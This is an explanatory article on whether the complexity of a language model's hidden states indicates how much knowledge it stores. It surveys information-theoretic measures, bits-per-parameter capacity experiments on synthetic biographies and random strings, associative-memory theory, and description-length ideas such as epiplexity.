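# Can the complexity of a large model's internal representations show how much knowledge it stores?

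## What it means to ask how much a model knows

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program running it picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats. During training, an algorithm goes through trillions of tokens of existing text and adjusts the numbers inside the network so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. No step in this process separately records a fact, but the trained network can complete "The capital of Germany is" and many less familiar sentences without looking anything up, so it must contain information about the world.

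It is harder to determine how much information a network stores. The size of its file on disk gives little more than an upper limit, because nothing in the file marks which numbers hold facts, which hold grammar and which hold nothing useful. Researchers therefore infer the amount. Some measure the patterns of activity inside the network while it processes text, and others judge by how good, or how well informed, its output is. People make the same inferences about world models, which are systems that simulate an environment such as a game or a physical scene.

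### Weights and hidden states

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion of them, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). They belong to 61 layers, which run in order. For every token position, each layer takes in a list of numbers, called a hidden state or activation, and computes a new one. The length of this list is the model's width, which is 7,168 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

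*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) explains that each layer of a text-generating network computes the state at a position from the previous layer's states at that position and all earlier ones. The state at the last position therefore carries information about the whole text so far, and researchers often use it when they want a single state to represent the input.

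A model stores its lasting knowledge in its weights, while a hidden state exists only for one input. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls the weights parametric memory and hidden states activation memory. If someone types a phone number into a chat, the model can repeat it ten messages later because the network keeps some of the values it computed while reading that message. The weights do not change, so the phone number is not available in a new conversation. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) makes much the same distinction.

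The leading hypothesis is that facts are stored in the weights of the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each position separately. In this view, the layers work as key-value memories. A pattern in the incoming hidden state acts as the key, and the layer adds the associated information to that state. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) lists the main evidence, including "knowledge neurons" that researchers have tied to particular facts, and causal tracing, which follows information through the network during recall and leads to the same layers.

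Models with the same width can have very different parameter counts. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 61 layers and a width of 7,168, the same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but with 688 billion parameters. According to its model card, Kimi K3 also has a width of 7,168, with 93 layers and 2.8 trillion parameters. Much of the difference comes from the "experts", alternative feed-forward blocks of which the network uses only a few for each token. A.X K2 chooses among 256 experts in a layer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro among 384 larger ones, and Kimi K3 among 896.

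### Measuring information in bits

Two theories supply the unit, and Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, set them side by side. Claude Shannon's theory of 1948 concerns sources that emit messages at random. The entropy of a source is the average information an observer gains from learning what it emitted:

H(X) = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x))

When N outcomes are equally likely, learning which one occurred gives log₂ N bits of information, so one character from a 32-character teletype alphabet carries 5 bits. An outcome that was certain in advance carries no information.

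Code length applies the same idea to a single outcome. In a code matched to a given set of probabilities, an outcome with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so an outcome with a probability of one in eight takes 3 bits and a near-certain one takes almost none. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token, so it can be used to compress text, and the code length of a document is the sum of −log₂ p over its tokens. Training minimises this same sum, which is why *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) describes current training as maximising compression. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, computed the sum for 80 models on a July 2026 collection of newly published text. On average, Gemma-4-31B, with 31 billion parameters, compressed the text to 6.00% of its original size, and Falcon-H1-0.5B, with half a billion, compressed it to 9.88%. Neither figure includes the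 size of the model itself.

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given object and then halts, and its definition doesn't involve probabilities. The first million binary digits of π look random, but a fixed program can print them given about thirty more bits that specify where to stop. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record. Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity can differ widely for a single object, since a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most one bit, while each message can have arbitrarily high Kolmogorov complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that if a source has a simple probability distribution, the average Kolmogorov complexity of its messages is close to its entropy. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so people who need a number for a neural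 network use code lengths instead.

### Capacity, stored knowledge, expressed knowledge, representational complexity

The word "knowledge" has no settled meaning when applied to language models. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) finds that researchers use it "somewhat haphazardly", usually to mean the ability to fill in the blank in a sentence. It also asks whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami, and its survey found that philosophers and computer scientists prefer different definitions. We can ask how much a model knows without settling that dispute if we work with narrower quantities.

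Suppose a table lists one million people, each with a random ten-digit phone number. Each digit has ten equally likely values, so a number carries 10 × log₂ 10, or about 33.2 bits, and the million numbers carry about 33 million bits (about four megabytes). The numbers follow no rule, so they can't be stored in fewer bits.

Now we train a network to give the number for each name. Its *stored knowledge* of the table is the information its weights hold about those numbers. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures this kind of quantity as the entropy of the data minus the code length of the data when the trained model is available to predict it. If, after some training, the network's predictions shorten the code for the phone numbers from 33 million bits to 8 million, the network holds 25 million bits of information about the table.

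*Capacity* is the most that a network of this design, trained by this procedure, could store. Morris and colleagues define it as the maximum of that same difference over all possible sources of data, and their experiments with small networks gave about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, about nine million parameters would hold the phone table. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter in another set-up, but treats its maxima as amounts achieved, not as upper limits. Capacity depends on the design and training method, not on what the network has learned. At the higher rate, a billion-parameter network would have room for the table a hundred times over, but if it trained on nothing else, it would hold only 33 million bits of phone numbers.

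*Expressed knowledge* is the part of the stored knowledge that appears in the output. If the network answers 700,000 of a million queries correctly, it expresses about 23 million bits, but its weights may still hold some of the numbers it got wrong. Models also fail to express real facts that they store. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model usually produces it when given either the original passage up to the answer or that passage with a question in place of its last sentence. They count it as known only if the model usually answers each of four questions correctly, two of which give the answer and ask for the subject. A model may correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which band first played at that club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98%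 of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without first generating intermediate reasoning. Since the test for encoding also relies on output, it can miss facts that the weights hold. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, examined hidden states instead and found that, on their measure, three smaller models held on average 40% more knowledge internally than their output probabilities showed.

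A model can also output things it never stored. As Morris and colleagues point out, a model that writes "cat" a thousand times on request has taken the word from the request. A model can also add two numbers correctly without having seen the sum before.

*Representational complexity* covers any measure of how elaborate the hidden states are, such as the number of dimensions they occupy or the number of distinct features they encode. While the network answers one phone query, the state at the last position must carry enough information to identify the person, about 20 bits for one name in a million, and then the number, which takes another 33 bits. The total is 53 bits, while the table holds 33 million. If the table had only a thousand people, it would hold a thousandth of the information, but the state would still have to carry about 43 bits. The other entries stay in the weights and don't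 have to affect the state, so measuring the state during a query gives little information about the size of the table.

In practice, researchers collect hidden states from many inputs and study them together as a set of points. In the phone example, the shape of this set would depend on how the network encodes digits. One possible scheme uses a separate direction for each digit at each of the ten places. This would take a hundred directions, whether the network stored a thousand phone numbers or a million.

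### The argument from representations

The inference from the inside says that a model with complex hidden states must hold a lot of knowledge. It rests on three premises:

1. Hidden states have a complexity that one can measure.
2. Models that store more have more complex hidden states.
3. Nothing else changes that complexity as much as stored knowledge does.

There are several measures for the first premise. Wei, Tan and colleagues (2024) use effective rank in *Diff-eRank*. They take the hidden states for every token of a text, subtract the average, scale each state to the same length, and calculate what share of the variation lies in each independent direction. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of those shares. It equals k when the variation is spread evenly over k directions, so it is 1 when all the variation lies in one direction. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language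 Models* (2025) reports another measure, intrinsic dimension, with values of roughly 5 to 38 in models of width 768 to 4,096.

Support for the second premise usually comes from task performance. *Layer by Layer* (2025) connects the entropy of hidden states to results on downstream tasks, partly through effective rank. Wei and colleagues compared five OPT models on text from a question-answering test. Their score is the effective rank of the untrained network minus that of the trained one, so a higher score means that training made the states *more* compact. The score rose from 1.41 at 125 million parameters to 3.03 at 13 billion, with a small dip in between, while accuracy rose from 28% to 37%. Wei and colleagues interpret this compaction as the removal of redundant information. Anyone who takes their result as a sign of stored knowledge is therefore relying on how far training has organised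 the states, which is different from how high their dimension is, and the second premise needs to be stated in terms of one or the other.

The third premise is often left unstated, but the inference needs it because it goes from a measurement back to its cause. A thermometer indicates the temperature only because little else moves the mercury. Other things that could affect the measured complexity of a model's representations include the choice of input text, the layer, the model's width and the training method.

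### The argument from outputs

The inference from the outside has a shorter form:

1. Good output needs stored structure.
2. Better output needs more of it.

So of two models, the one with the better output has more structure stored in its weights. "Structure" deliberately includes more than facts, because a grammatical rule improves predictions as surely as a date does.

The phone table shows why the first premise is appealing. Nobody can predict random digits better than one time in ten without information about those particular digits, so every bit saved in code length on the table is a bit that the network stores. The second premise is based on how results improve with model size. Tan and colleagues found that the Qwen3.5 models compress new text to 8.62% of its original size at 0.8 billion parameters, 7.75% at 1.9 billion, 6.98% at 4.2 billion and 6.59% at 9 billion. Across models, better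 compression went with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

Tests of factual recall separate models more sharply than tests of reasoning do. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 55.2 and the base version of the smaller V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, scored 30.1. The two were less than a point apart on a standard set of reasoning problems. *DeepSeek-V4* attributes the finished Flash model's weaker knowledge results to its smaller size. But the older DeepSeek-V3.2, with 671 billion parameters, scored only 28.3 on SimpleQA Verified. If we infer knowledge from outputs, Flash holds slightly more of this kind of knowledge than a model more than twice its size, so an estimate of how much a model knows does not by itself establish how many parameters it has. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*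 (2026) makes that further inference, estimating the parameter counts of closed models from the facts they can recall.

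## Stored facts counted in bits per parameter

A score on SimpleQA Verified can rank two models, but nobody can convert it into bits, because nobody knows how much information the training text contained or how often each fact appeared in it. Some researchers avoid this problem by inventing the facts. They draw them at random from lists of known length, as in the phone table, so they know exactly how many bits the facts contain and can work out how many of those a network has stored.

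### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated up to 20 million fictional people. Each has a name from a pool of 160 million and six attributes, which a program picks independently at random. The program then writes a short biography of each person, choosing from 50 wordings for each kind of sentence and shuffling the sentences. The network therefore almost never sees the same paragraph twice and cannot succeed by reciting one.

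There are 67,200 possible birth dates (16.0 bits), 200 birth cities (7.6 bits), 300 universities (8.2 bits), 100 majors (6.6 bits), 263 employers (8.0 bits) and two genders (1 bit). Before rounding, these add up to about 47.6 bits per person. The network also has to learn which names occur, but not in any particular order. For N people, this takes about log₂(160 million / N) bits per name, compared with about 27 bits to pick one name out of 160 million. For a million people, it is log₂ 160, or 7.3 bits per name. A million biographies therefore contain about 55 million bits of facts.

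The network's average loss on this text would be a poor guide to how many of those bits it has learned, because most of the tokens belong to stock phrases about where somebody grew up or studied. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the tokens that spell out a name or an attribute. The loss they use is the code length of those tokens, which is what the network's predictions still leave to specify about each person. Their Theorem 3.2, in simplified form, compares this remainder with the total:

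bits in the weights ≥ N × [(log₂ N₀ − name loss) + (log₂ S₀ − attribute loss)]

Here N₀ is the number of possible names, S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, and both losses are in bits per person. A network that has stored every attribute has an attribute loss of zero and scores the full 47.6 bits, while one that has stored the lists but nothing about the individuals has a loss of 47.6 bits and scores zero. A network with partial knowledge scores in between. If it has narrowed someone's birth city from 200 candidates to ten equally likely ones, for example, it gains log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. The name loss never reaches zero because even a perfect network has to spread its probability over N names, so a name is worth 7.3 bits here instead of 27.

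The bound is easiest to understand for the attributes. Suppose we want to send everyone's attributes to a person who already has the list of names. We could send the network's weights, followed by a code for whatever its predictions leave uncertain. Averaged over random data sets, this message cannot be shorter than the entropy of the attributes, so the weights must take up at least the entropy minus the length of the code. The bound need not hold for one fixed table, because a designer could build the answers into the program and need no trained weights.

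Dividing the right-hand side by the number of parameters gives what Allen-Zhu and Li call the capacity ratio, in bits per parameter. They trained GPT-2-style networks with 1 million to half a billion parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people, showing each fact 1,000 times. The best networks consistently reached at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the million biographies would take about 27 million parameters. Networks learned their data almost perfectly when it held at most 1.8 bits per parameter, so about 30 million parameters would be a safe choice.

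The ratio of 2 bits per parameter hardly depended on the network's depth or width. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks included a two-layer one of width 1,280 and a sixteen-layer one of width 512, so the first had hidden states two and a half times as long as the second. In these experiments, capacity depended on the total number of parameters, and the length of the hidden state mattered only through its effect on that total.

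Allen-Zhu and Li also checked whether the networks could use what they had stored. They trained each network further on questions and answers about half of the people, then tested it on questions about the other half. The networks could use most of the stored facts to answer these questions, and accuracy was about 1.2 times lower only for networks at the very edge of their capacity. This depended on training with varied wordings of each biography. When each person had a single fixed biography, the networks stored nearly as many bits but could use hardly any of the facts to answer questions.

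### Exposure, architecture and junk

The figure of 2 bits per parameter depends on each fact appearing 1,000 times during training, usually in different words. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. One pass through a large web crawl might expose a network to the capital of the United States a million times and to an obscure village's founding date once.

At 1,000 exposures, architecture made little difference to capacity. Llama and Mistral matched GPT-2, and so did a version of GPT-2 with no feed-forward layers. This last result qualifies the hypothesis that facts are stored in feed-forward layers, because the attention layers, which carry information between positions, can evidently store them too. At 100 exposures, removing the feed-forward layers cut capacity by more than a factor of 1.5, and Llama and Mistral had lower capacity than GPT-2 by a factor of 1.3.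 Allen-Zhu and Li traced that gap to a "gated" type of feed-forward layer that is harder to train. A later paper in the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), uses the 100-exposure test to compare new designs because longer training lets most of them catch up.

Mixture-of-experts networks also used nearly all their parameters for storage. Allen-Zhu and Li gave GPT-2 32 small experts per layer, so it used only 8.8% of its parameters for any one token. Counting all the experts, its capacity per parameter was lower than the ordinary network's by a factor of 1.3 after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and by a factor of 1.5 after 100.

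Irrelevant text did far more damage. In one experiment, an eighth of the training tokens described the people of interest, and the rest described people from a separate group of 100 million. At 100 exposures to the useful facts, the network stored about 0.05 bits per parameter about the people of interest, 20 times less than without the irrelevant text. The irrelevant text slowed the learning of the useful facts rather than filling the weights with competing ones, because each person in it came up so rarely that the network learned almost nothing about them. More training recovered much of the loss. At 1,000 exposures, capacity was only 1.3 times lower than at 100 exposures without the irrelevant text.

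The seven-eighths that was junk did no harm when it described the same 1,000 people over and over. The 20-fold loss at 100 exposures also shrank to a factor of two when Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful biography, much as a web page might begin with "wikipedia.org". Without being given the token's meaning, the network learned to take in more from the text that followed it.

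Training on one useful kind of text can interfere with learning from another. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) describes networks with 35 million parameters that learned facts about 15,000 people from biographies and from question-and-answer pairs. They answered nearly all the questions correctly but completed biographies less well than networks that used separate tokens for the two formats. The paper attributes this to competition for limited capacity. But at 2 bits per parameter, such a network could store more than 4,000 bits per person, so the cause may be training more than a lack of capacity.

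### Rounding the weights

Allen-Zhu and Li trained with 16-bit numbers and then rounded the finished weights. Rounding to 8 bits (int8) had a negligible effect on capacity, so facts took up about 2 of the 8 bits in each rounded weight. Rounding to 4 bits (int4) reduced capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter. They suggested that good 4-bit networks might need to be trained with 4-bit weights.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, tested this with the same kind of biographies. One of their networks is close to the worked example above. It has 27.3 million parameters and was trained on biographies of 1.12 million people. The data contained about 61 million bits, and the 16-bit network stored about 47 million of them, or 1.72 per parameter. The table gives bits per parameter for this network at different precisions. The standard schedule shrinks the training adjustments gradually,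 while the short cooldown keeps them large until the last tenth of training.

| Precision of weights | Rounded after training | Trained at this precision, standard schedule | Trained at this precision, short cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | – | 1.72 | 1.64 |
| 8-bit | 1.67–1.71 | 1.59 | 1.68 |
| 4-bit | 0.12–0.17 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 3-bit | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Three possible values | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

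Under the standard schedule, the networks whose weights had three possible values first gained capacity and then lost most of it before training ended. Their final score was 11 times lower than the 16-bit network's, although their perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, was only 1.58 times higher. A modest difference in prediction quality can therefore accompany a large difference in measured knowledge.

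But the score may exaggerate how much knowledge was lost. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced the collapse to the birth month, which neither the three-valued networks nor the 16-bit one had learned to predict better than chance. The collapsing networks kept guessing the month, but with increasingly extreme confidence. An even guess among twelve months has a loss of 3.6 bits, while a confident mistake can have a much larger one. Because the score adds up the losses on all attributes, errors about the month cancelled the credit for the rest. The networks' other predictions had not changed. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar applied the estimator that Morris and colleagues use, they found no drop, and they leave open how much knowledge the networks actually lost.

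### Random strings

Even invented biographies contain English, so a network has to use some of its weights for grammar and phrasing, which don't count towards the stored facts. Morris and colleagues avoided this by training small networks on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token then carries 11 bits and each string 704 bits, and there is no pattern to learn. They measured memorisation by the code length saved, as in the phone-table example.

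A network memorises all of its data if it is large enough. As the number of strings grows, the total it memorises rises and then levels off. A network with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, the content of about 36,000 strings. With more strings than that, it memorised less of each one.

Across sixteen combinations of depth and width, networks stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with weights in bf16, a 16-bit format, and 3.83 with weights in fp32, a 32-bit format. Doubling the bits in each weight therefore raised storage by only 9%. Individual bf16 networks ranged from 2.86 to 3.94. A line fitted to the results gives the headline figure of 3.6. Morris and colleagues regard their measurements as lower bounds because training may not find the best possible weights.

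Real text needs a further distinction. A network may correctly complete a training sentence that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰ because it remembers the digits or because it can multiply. Morris and colleagues call the first case *unintended memorisation*, which is information about the particular data set, and the second *generalisation*, which is information about the process that produced the data. To separate them, they bring in a reference model that stands for the general patterns:

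unintended memorisation of x = −log₂ p_ref(x) + log₂ max(p_model(x), p_ref(x))

Unintended memorisation is the number of bits that the trained network saves beyond what the reference model saves. If the reference model predicts the sentence at least as well, the result is zero. For random strings, the right reference is an even guess over all tokens, so every saved bit counts as memorisation, which makes these strings suitable for measuring capacity. For text, the result depends on the choice of reference. Morris and colleagues used both a model of the same size trained on all the data and a more capable one, and the same network has different amounts of unintended memorisation relative to each.

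Morris and colleagues then trained networks on deduplicated 64-token sequences of web text. The networks memorised the data as long as it fitted within their capacity. Predictions on unseen text got worse as the amount of data approached capacity, then improved quickly once it exceeded capacity, a pattern known as double descent. The researchers theorise that a network without room to store each sequence separately has to share information between sequences, and that this shared information also applies to new text. With enough data, the networks completed training sequences from their first 32 tokens no more often than unseen ones, so their successes came from generalisation.

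This holds for typical sequences, but rare ones can be exceptions. Morris and colleagues trained a network with 20 million parameters on more English text than it could hold. Of the 20 sequences it memorised best, 17 contained tokens from other languages, and it could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full from a single token.

### Why the figures differ

Both methods subtract a remaining code length from a known entropy, so the 2-bit and 3.6-bit figures are in the same unit. Morris and colleagues say the 2-bit figure was estimated by quantisation (rounding the weights), but Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from the loss and used quantisation only as a separate test.

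The most obvious difference is in the data. Every token in a random string counts towards the score, but a network trained on biographies must also learn the sentence templates, recognise names that span several tokens, and know the lists of cities and universities, none of which counts.

The amount of training also differs. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings in each, so each string in a data set of 36,000 came up more than 50,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li stopped at 1,000 exposures per fact. When Morris and colleagues used 8 million strings, each came up only about 256 times, and the total stored fell to little more than half its usual level. They expected further training to raise it.

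The number of bits per parameter also depends on which parameters are counted. A network has a table with one row of parameters for each token in its vocabulary. Allen-Zhu and Li leave out the rows for tokens that never occur in the biographies, which reduces the count for the smallest standard GPT-2 from 124 million parameters to 88 million. If that network stores 2 bits per counted parameter, it stores about 1.4 bits per parameter when all 124 million are counted.

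The two experiments differ in all these respects at once, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of them. Longer training does not seem to be the whole explanation. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained networks on each random fact up to 40,000 times and got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger data sets. However, they required perfect recall, and they attribute the way capacity scaled in earlier work to limited tuning and training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* follows the method of Morris and colleagues but uses random labels instead of random strings. Its figure of 0.78 bits per parameter rises only to 0.83 if the fitted line has to pass through zero. Each of these constants describes a particular kind of data combined with a particular training procedure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses a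 theoretical range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter to relate facts to model size, which already leaves an uncertainty of a factor of two.

### How weights can hold facts

In these experiments, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Recent theory explains why, starting with a simple memory that consists of one table of weights, W, with d rows and d columns. Each fact links a key, such as a city, to a target, such as its country, and both are lists of d random numbers. To recall a fact, the memory multiplies the key by W and scores every target by how well it matches the result. Recall succeeds if the correct target gets the highest score.

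Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved exactly how large W has to be when the number of facts n is large. Storing all n facts requires

d² ≈ 2n · ln n

With noticeably fewer weights, no choice of W works. The logarithm appears because the correct target must score higher than every wrong one. If we scale the correct target's score to about 1, the wrong targets' scores scatter around zero with a typical size of √n/d. The highest of n such scores is about √(2 ln n) times that size. Setting this maximum equal to 1 gives the formula.

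For a million facts, the formula 2n · ln n gives about 28 million weights. Each fact identifies one of n targets, which takes about log₂ n bits. Dividing the total bits for all n facts by the number of weights gives about 0.72 bits per weight, regardless of the number of facts. This is lower than the values measured for whole networks, but they aren't directly comparable because the keys and targets here are random and fixed, while a real network adjusts its own during training.

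Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, reached the same threshold by a different method and examined the best W. The Hebbian rule, a simple way to fill the table, adds up one pattern of weights per fact, each linking a key to its target. This makes the correct scores high on average, but they vary widely. The best W instead raises each correct score only just above the level that the strongest competitor is likely to reach.

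They also studied a memory that passes the signal through a narrow middle layer. With a middle layer a quarter as wide as the input, n · ln n can still reach about 0.31 d², compared with 0.50 d² without the bottleneck, so the memory can hold well over half as many facts.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a one-layer transformer can store facts in either its attention weights or its feed-forward weights, using a number of parameters roughly proportional to the number of facts. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that, after long training, networks without feed-forward layers had as much capacity as networks with them. The proof doesn't show that training will find suitable weights, but according to *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026), one-layer transformers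 trained in the ordinary way do reach the best possible scaling when their inputs are short.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give explicit weights for a feed-forward layer that stores any given list of facts. The layer multiplies the key by two random tables, then multiplies the two results together entry by entry. This produces a longer list of numbers in which different keys interfere less. A third table, filled by the Hebbian rule, links each of these lists to its target. Storing F facts takes a number of parameters proportional to F · log F. No design with a fixed number of bits per parameter can improve on this rate, because picking one of F targets for each fact takes log₂ F bits.

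Garcia and colleagues call their construction optimal in this sense, which concerns only the rate of growth, not the constant factor. A layer holding 0.1 bits per parameter and one holding 3.6 would both qualify. The constant matters in practice, since their best hand-built version still needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained layer that holds the same facts.

Storing facts is harder for a layer inside a network than for one on its own, because the attention layer before it delivers a slightly distorted key. The correct target then has to score higher than the others by a clear margin, which uses up some capacity. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) had already found such a trade-off between how many facts a layer holds and how well the rest of the network can use them. Garcia and colleagues showed that their layers work in a small network and can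 be exchanged for one another. They trained a one-layer network to name each book's author, then replaced its feed-forward layer with one in which they had changed a tenth of the facts. The network gave the new answers almost without error and kept the old ones elsewhere, while its predictions of other words hardly changed, which shows that the facts in that network were in the replaced layer. They have not yet extended the analysis to large pretrained models, where facts may be stored across many layers.

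### From invented facts to web text

These results let us estimate the most a model could store in practice if we know its design and size. At 2 bits each, the 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro could hold 3.2 trillion bits, or about 400 gigabytes. If the model's experts reduce its capacity by the same factor of 1.3 that Allen-Zhu and Li found, the estimate falls to about 2.5 trillion bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it rises to 5.8 trillion. These estimates are extrapolated from much smaller networks, and the only strict limit is the total number of bits in the weights.

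To work out from this ceiling how much the model actually stores, we would need to know how often each fact appeared in its training data and how much of the rest was junk. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, those two conditions alone changed the result 40-fold, from 2 bits per parameter to about 0.05. We would also need to know how many bits of facts the text contained. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They estimate that those sources total about 20.5 billion words and believe they contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. That is less than 0.7 bits per word, but nobody has counted these bits as they have the 47.6 bits in a biography.

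Comparisons of real models also suggest that size alone does not determine how much a model memorises. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that larger models memorise a larger share of training sequences, but that the share varies widely between model families. It was nearly 10% for StarCoder and lowest for the first generation of OLMo, which was trained on a larger collection of text. More capable models did not necessarily memorise more.

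## General structure and memorised detail

The number of bits a network stores does not show whether it has learned rules or memorised a list. Morris and colleagues filled a network with 25 million bits of random strings, and it had learned no rule. By contrast, a program of a few lines can add any two five-digit numbers, while a table of the sums for all 8.1 billion ordered pairs would take up more than 100 billion bits. A network that had learned to add could store far fewer bits than one that had memorised a hundredth of the table, and it would answer more questions correctly.

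Output quality may not show the difference either. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that a network can reach the same loss by memorising its training data, which uses a relatively large fraction of its weights, or by finding a general solution, which uses a small fraction.

### Two-part descriptions

The minimum description length principle offers a way to separate structure from detail. It describes data in two parts, a model and a code for whatever the model fails to predict:

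total length = L(H) + log₂(1/P(x | H))

L(H) is the number of bits it takes to write down the model H, and P(x | H) is the probability that H gives to the data x. The best model has the smallest total of L(H) and −log₂ P(x | H), the number of bits needed to encode the data using the model. For a million characters that alternate between 0 and 1, a very short program predicts everything, so the data need almost no further bits. For a million coin tosses, the model is just as short ("heads and tails are equally likely"), but encoding the data takes a million bits.

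The phone table from the earlier example is harder to split. One description uses a model that treats all digits as equally likely and needs 33 million bits for the second part. Another puts the table inside the model, which then takes 33 million bits and leaves nothing for the second part. The totals are almost the same, so for a single table the principle gives little reason to prefer either description.

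Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, settle such cases by averaging over all the data that a source might produce. They also limit how long the model may run. Among all programs P that finish within time T, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E is the average over possible data sets X. The *epiplexity* of the source is |P*|, the length of the best program. Its *time-bounded entropy* is E[log₂(1/P*(X))], the average number of bits still needed once that program has made its predictions. A program containing one random phone table is no help with the next random table, so the best program for random phone numbers is the short one. Their epiplexity is close to zero and their time-bounded entropy is 33 million bits.

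Epiplexity and stored knowledge can therefore differ completely. The network with 25 million bits of random strings in its weights had learned from a source with almost no epiplexity. (Morris and colleagues draw a related line when they separate unintended memorisation from generalisation.)

But epiplexity also counts some memorised detail. Suppose the phone table is fixed and thousands of documents quote from it. For a network that predicts each document separately, storing a number takes about 33 bits once and saves 33 bits in every document that quotes it. The shortest description then keeps the number in the model, where it counts towards epiplexity just as a rule of grammar does. Epiplexity leaves out detail that would not help predict new data from the same source.

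### Short rules and long programs

An older measure, sophistication, also separates structure from randomness, but it gives programs unlimited time to run. Many complicated objects therefore count as simple, because a short program could produce them if it ran long enough. Finzi and colleagues argue that this makes sophistication a poor guide to what a real learner can extract, and they show what a time limit changes.

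A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits of output, the output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits. Its Kolmogorov complexity is hardly larger, since the seed and the generator together reproduce the string. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, the time-bounded entropy of such output is close to its full length, while its epiplexity stays close to a constant. A network can therefore learn nothing from the output. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

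Other short programs produce data with a lot to learn. In an elementary cellular automaton, each cell in a row is on or off, and its next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours, so eight bits specify the whole rule. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the networks soon predicted everything, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so entropy was high and there was no epiplexity. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and epiplexity was high.

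In Conway's Game of Life, a live cell on a grid survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. These rules produce stable blocks, blinking patterns and "gliders" that travel across the grid. An observer with enough computing time can predict a distant future state with a short program that applies the rules again and again. An observer with less computing time needs a longer program, with more stored structure, to recognise the patterns, use their speeds and work out what happens when they collide.

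Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of this effect, but they demonstrated the effect with rule 54. Some of their networks predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others first wrote out the row after every fourth step. With little computing power, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Above a certain level of computing power, the step-by-step networks gave the shorter description, and epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because these networks had learned the simple rule itself. This is a counterexample to the premise that better output needs more stored structure. Finzi and colleagues expect such cases to be uncommon with natural data, where more computing power usually lets a model learn more structure.

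AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is also short, yet the network has tens of millions of parameters. A short program could find perfect play by searching every continuation, but the search time would grow exponentially with the size of the board. The network instead stores the results of a long computation in a form that is quick to use.

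### Estimates from the training run

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks and look for a short code that reproduces a trained one. They encode the training process instead of listing the weights, which would be wasteful because the list is as long after ten training steps as after a million.

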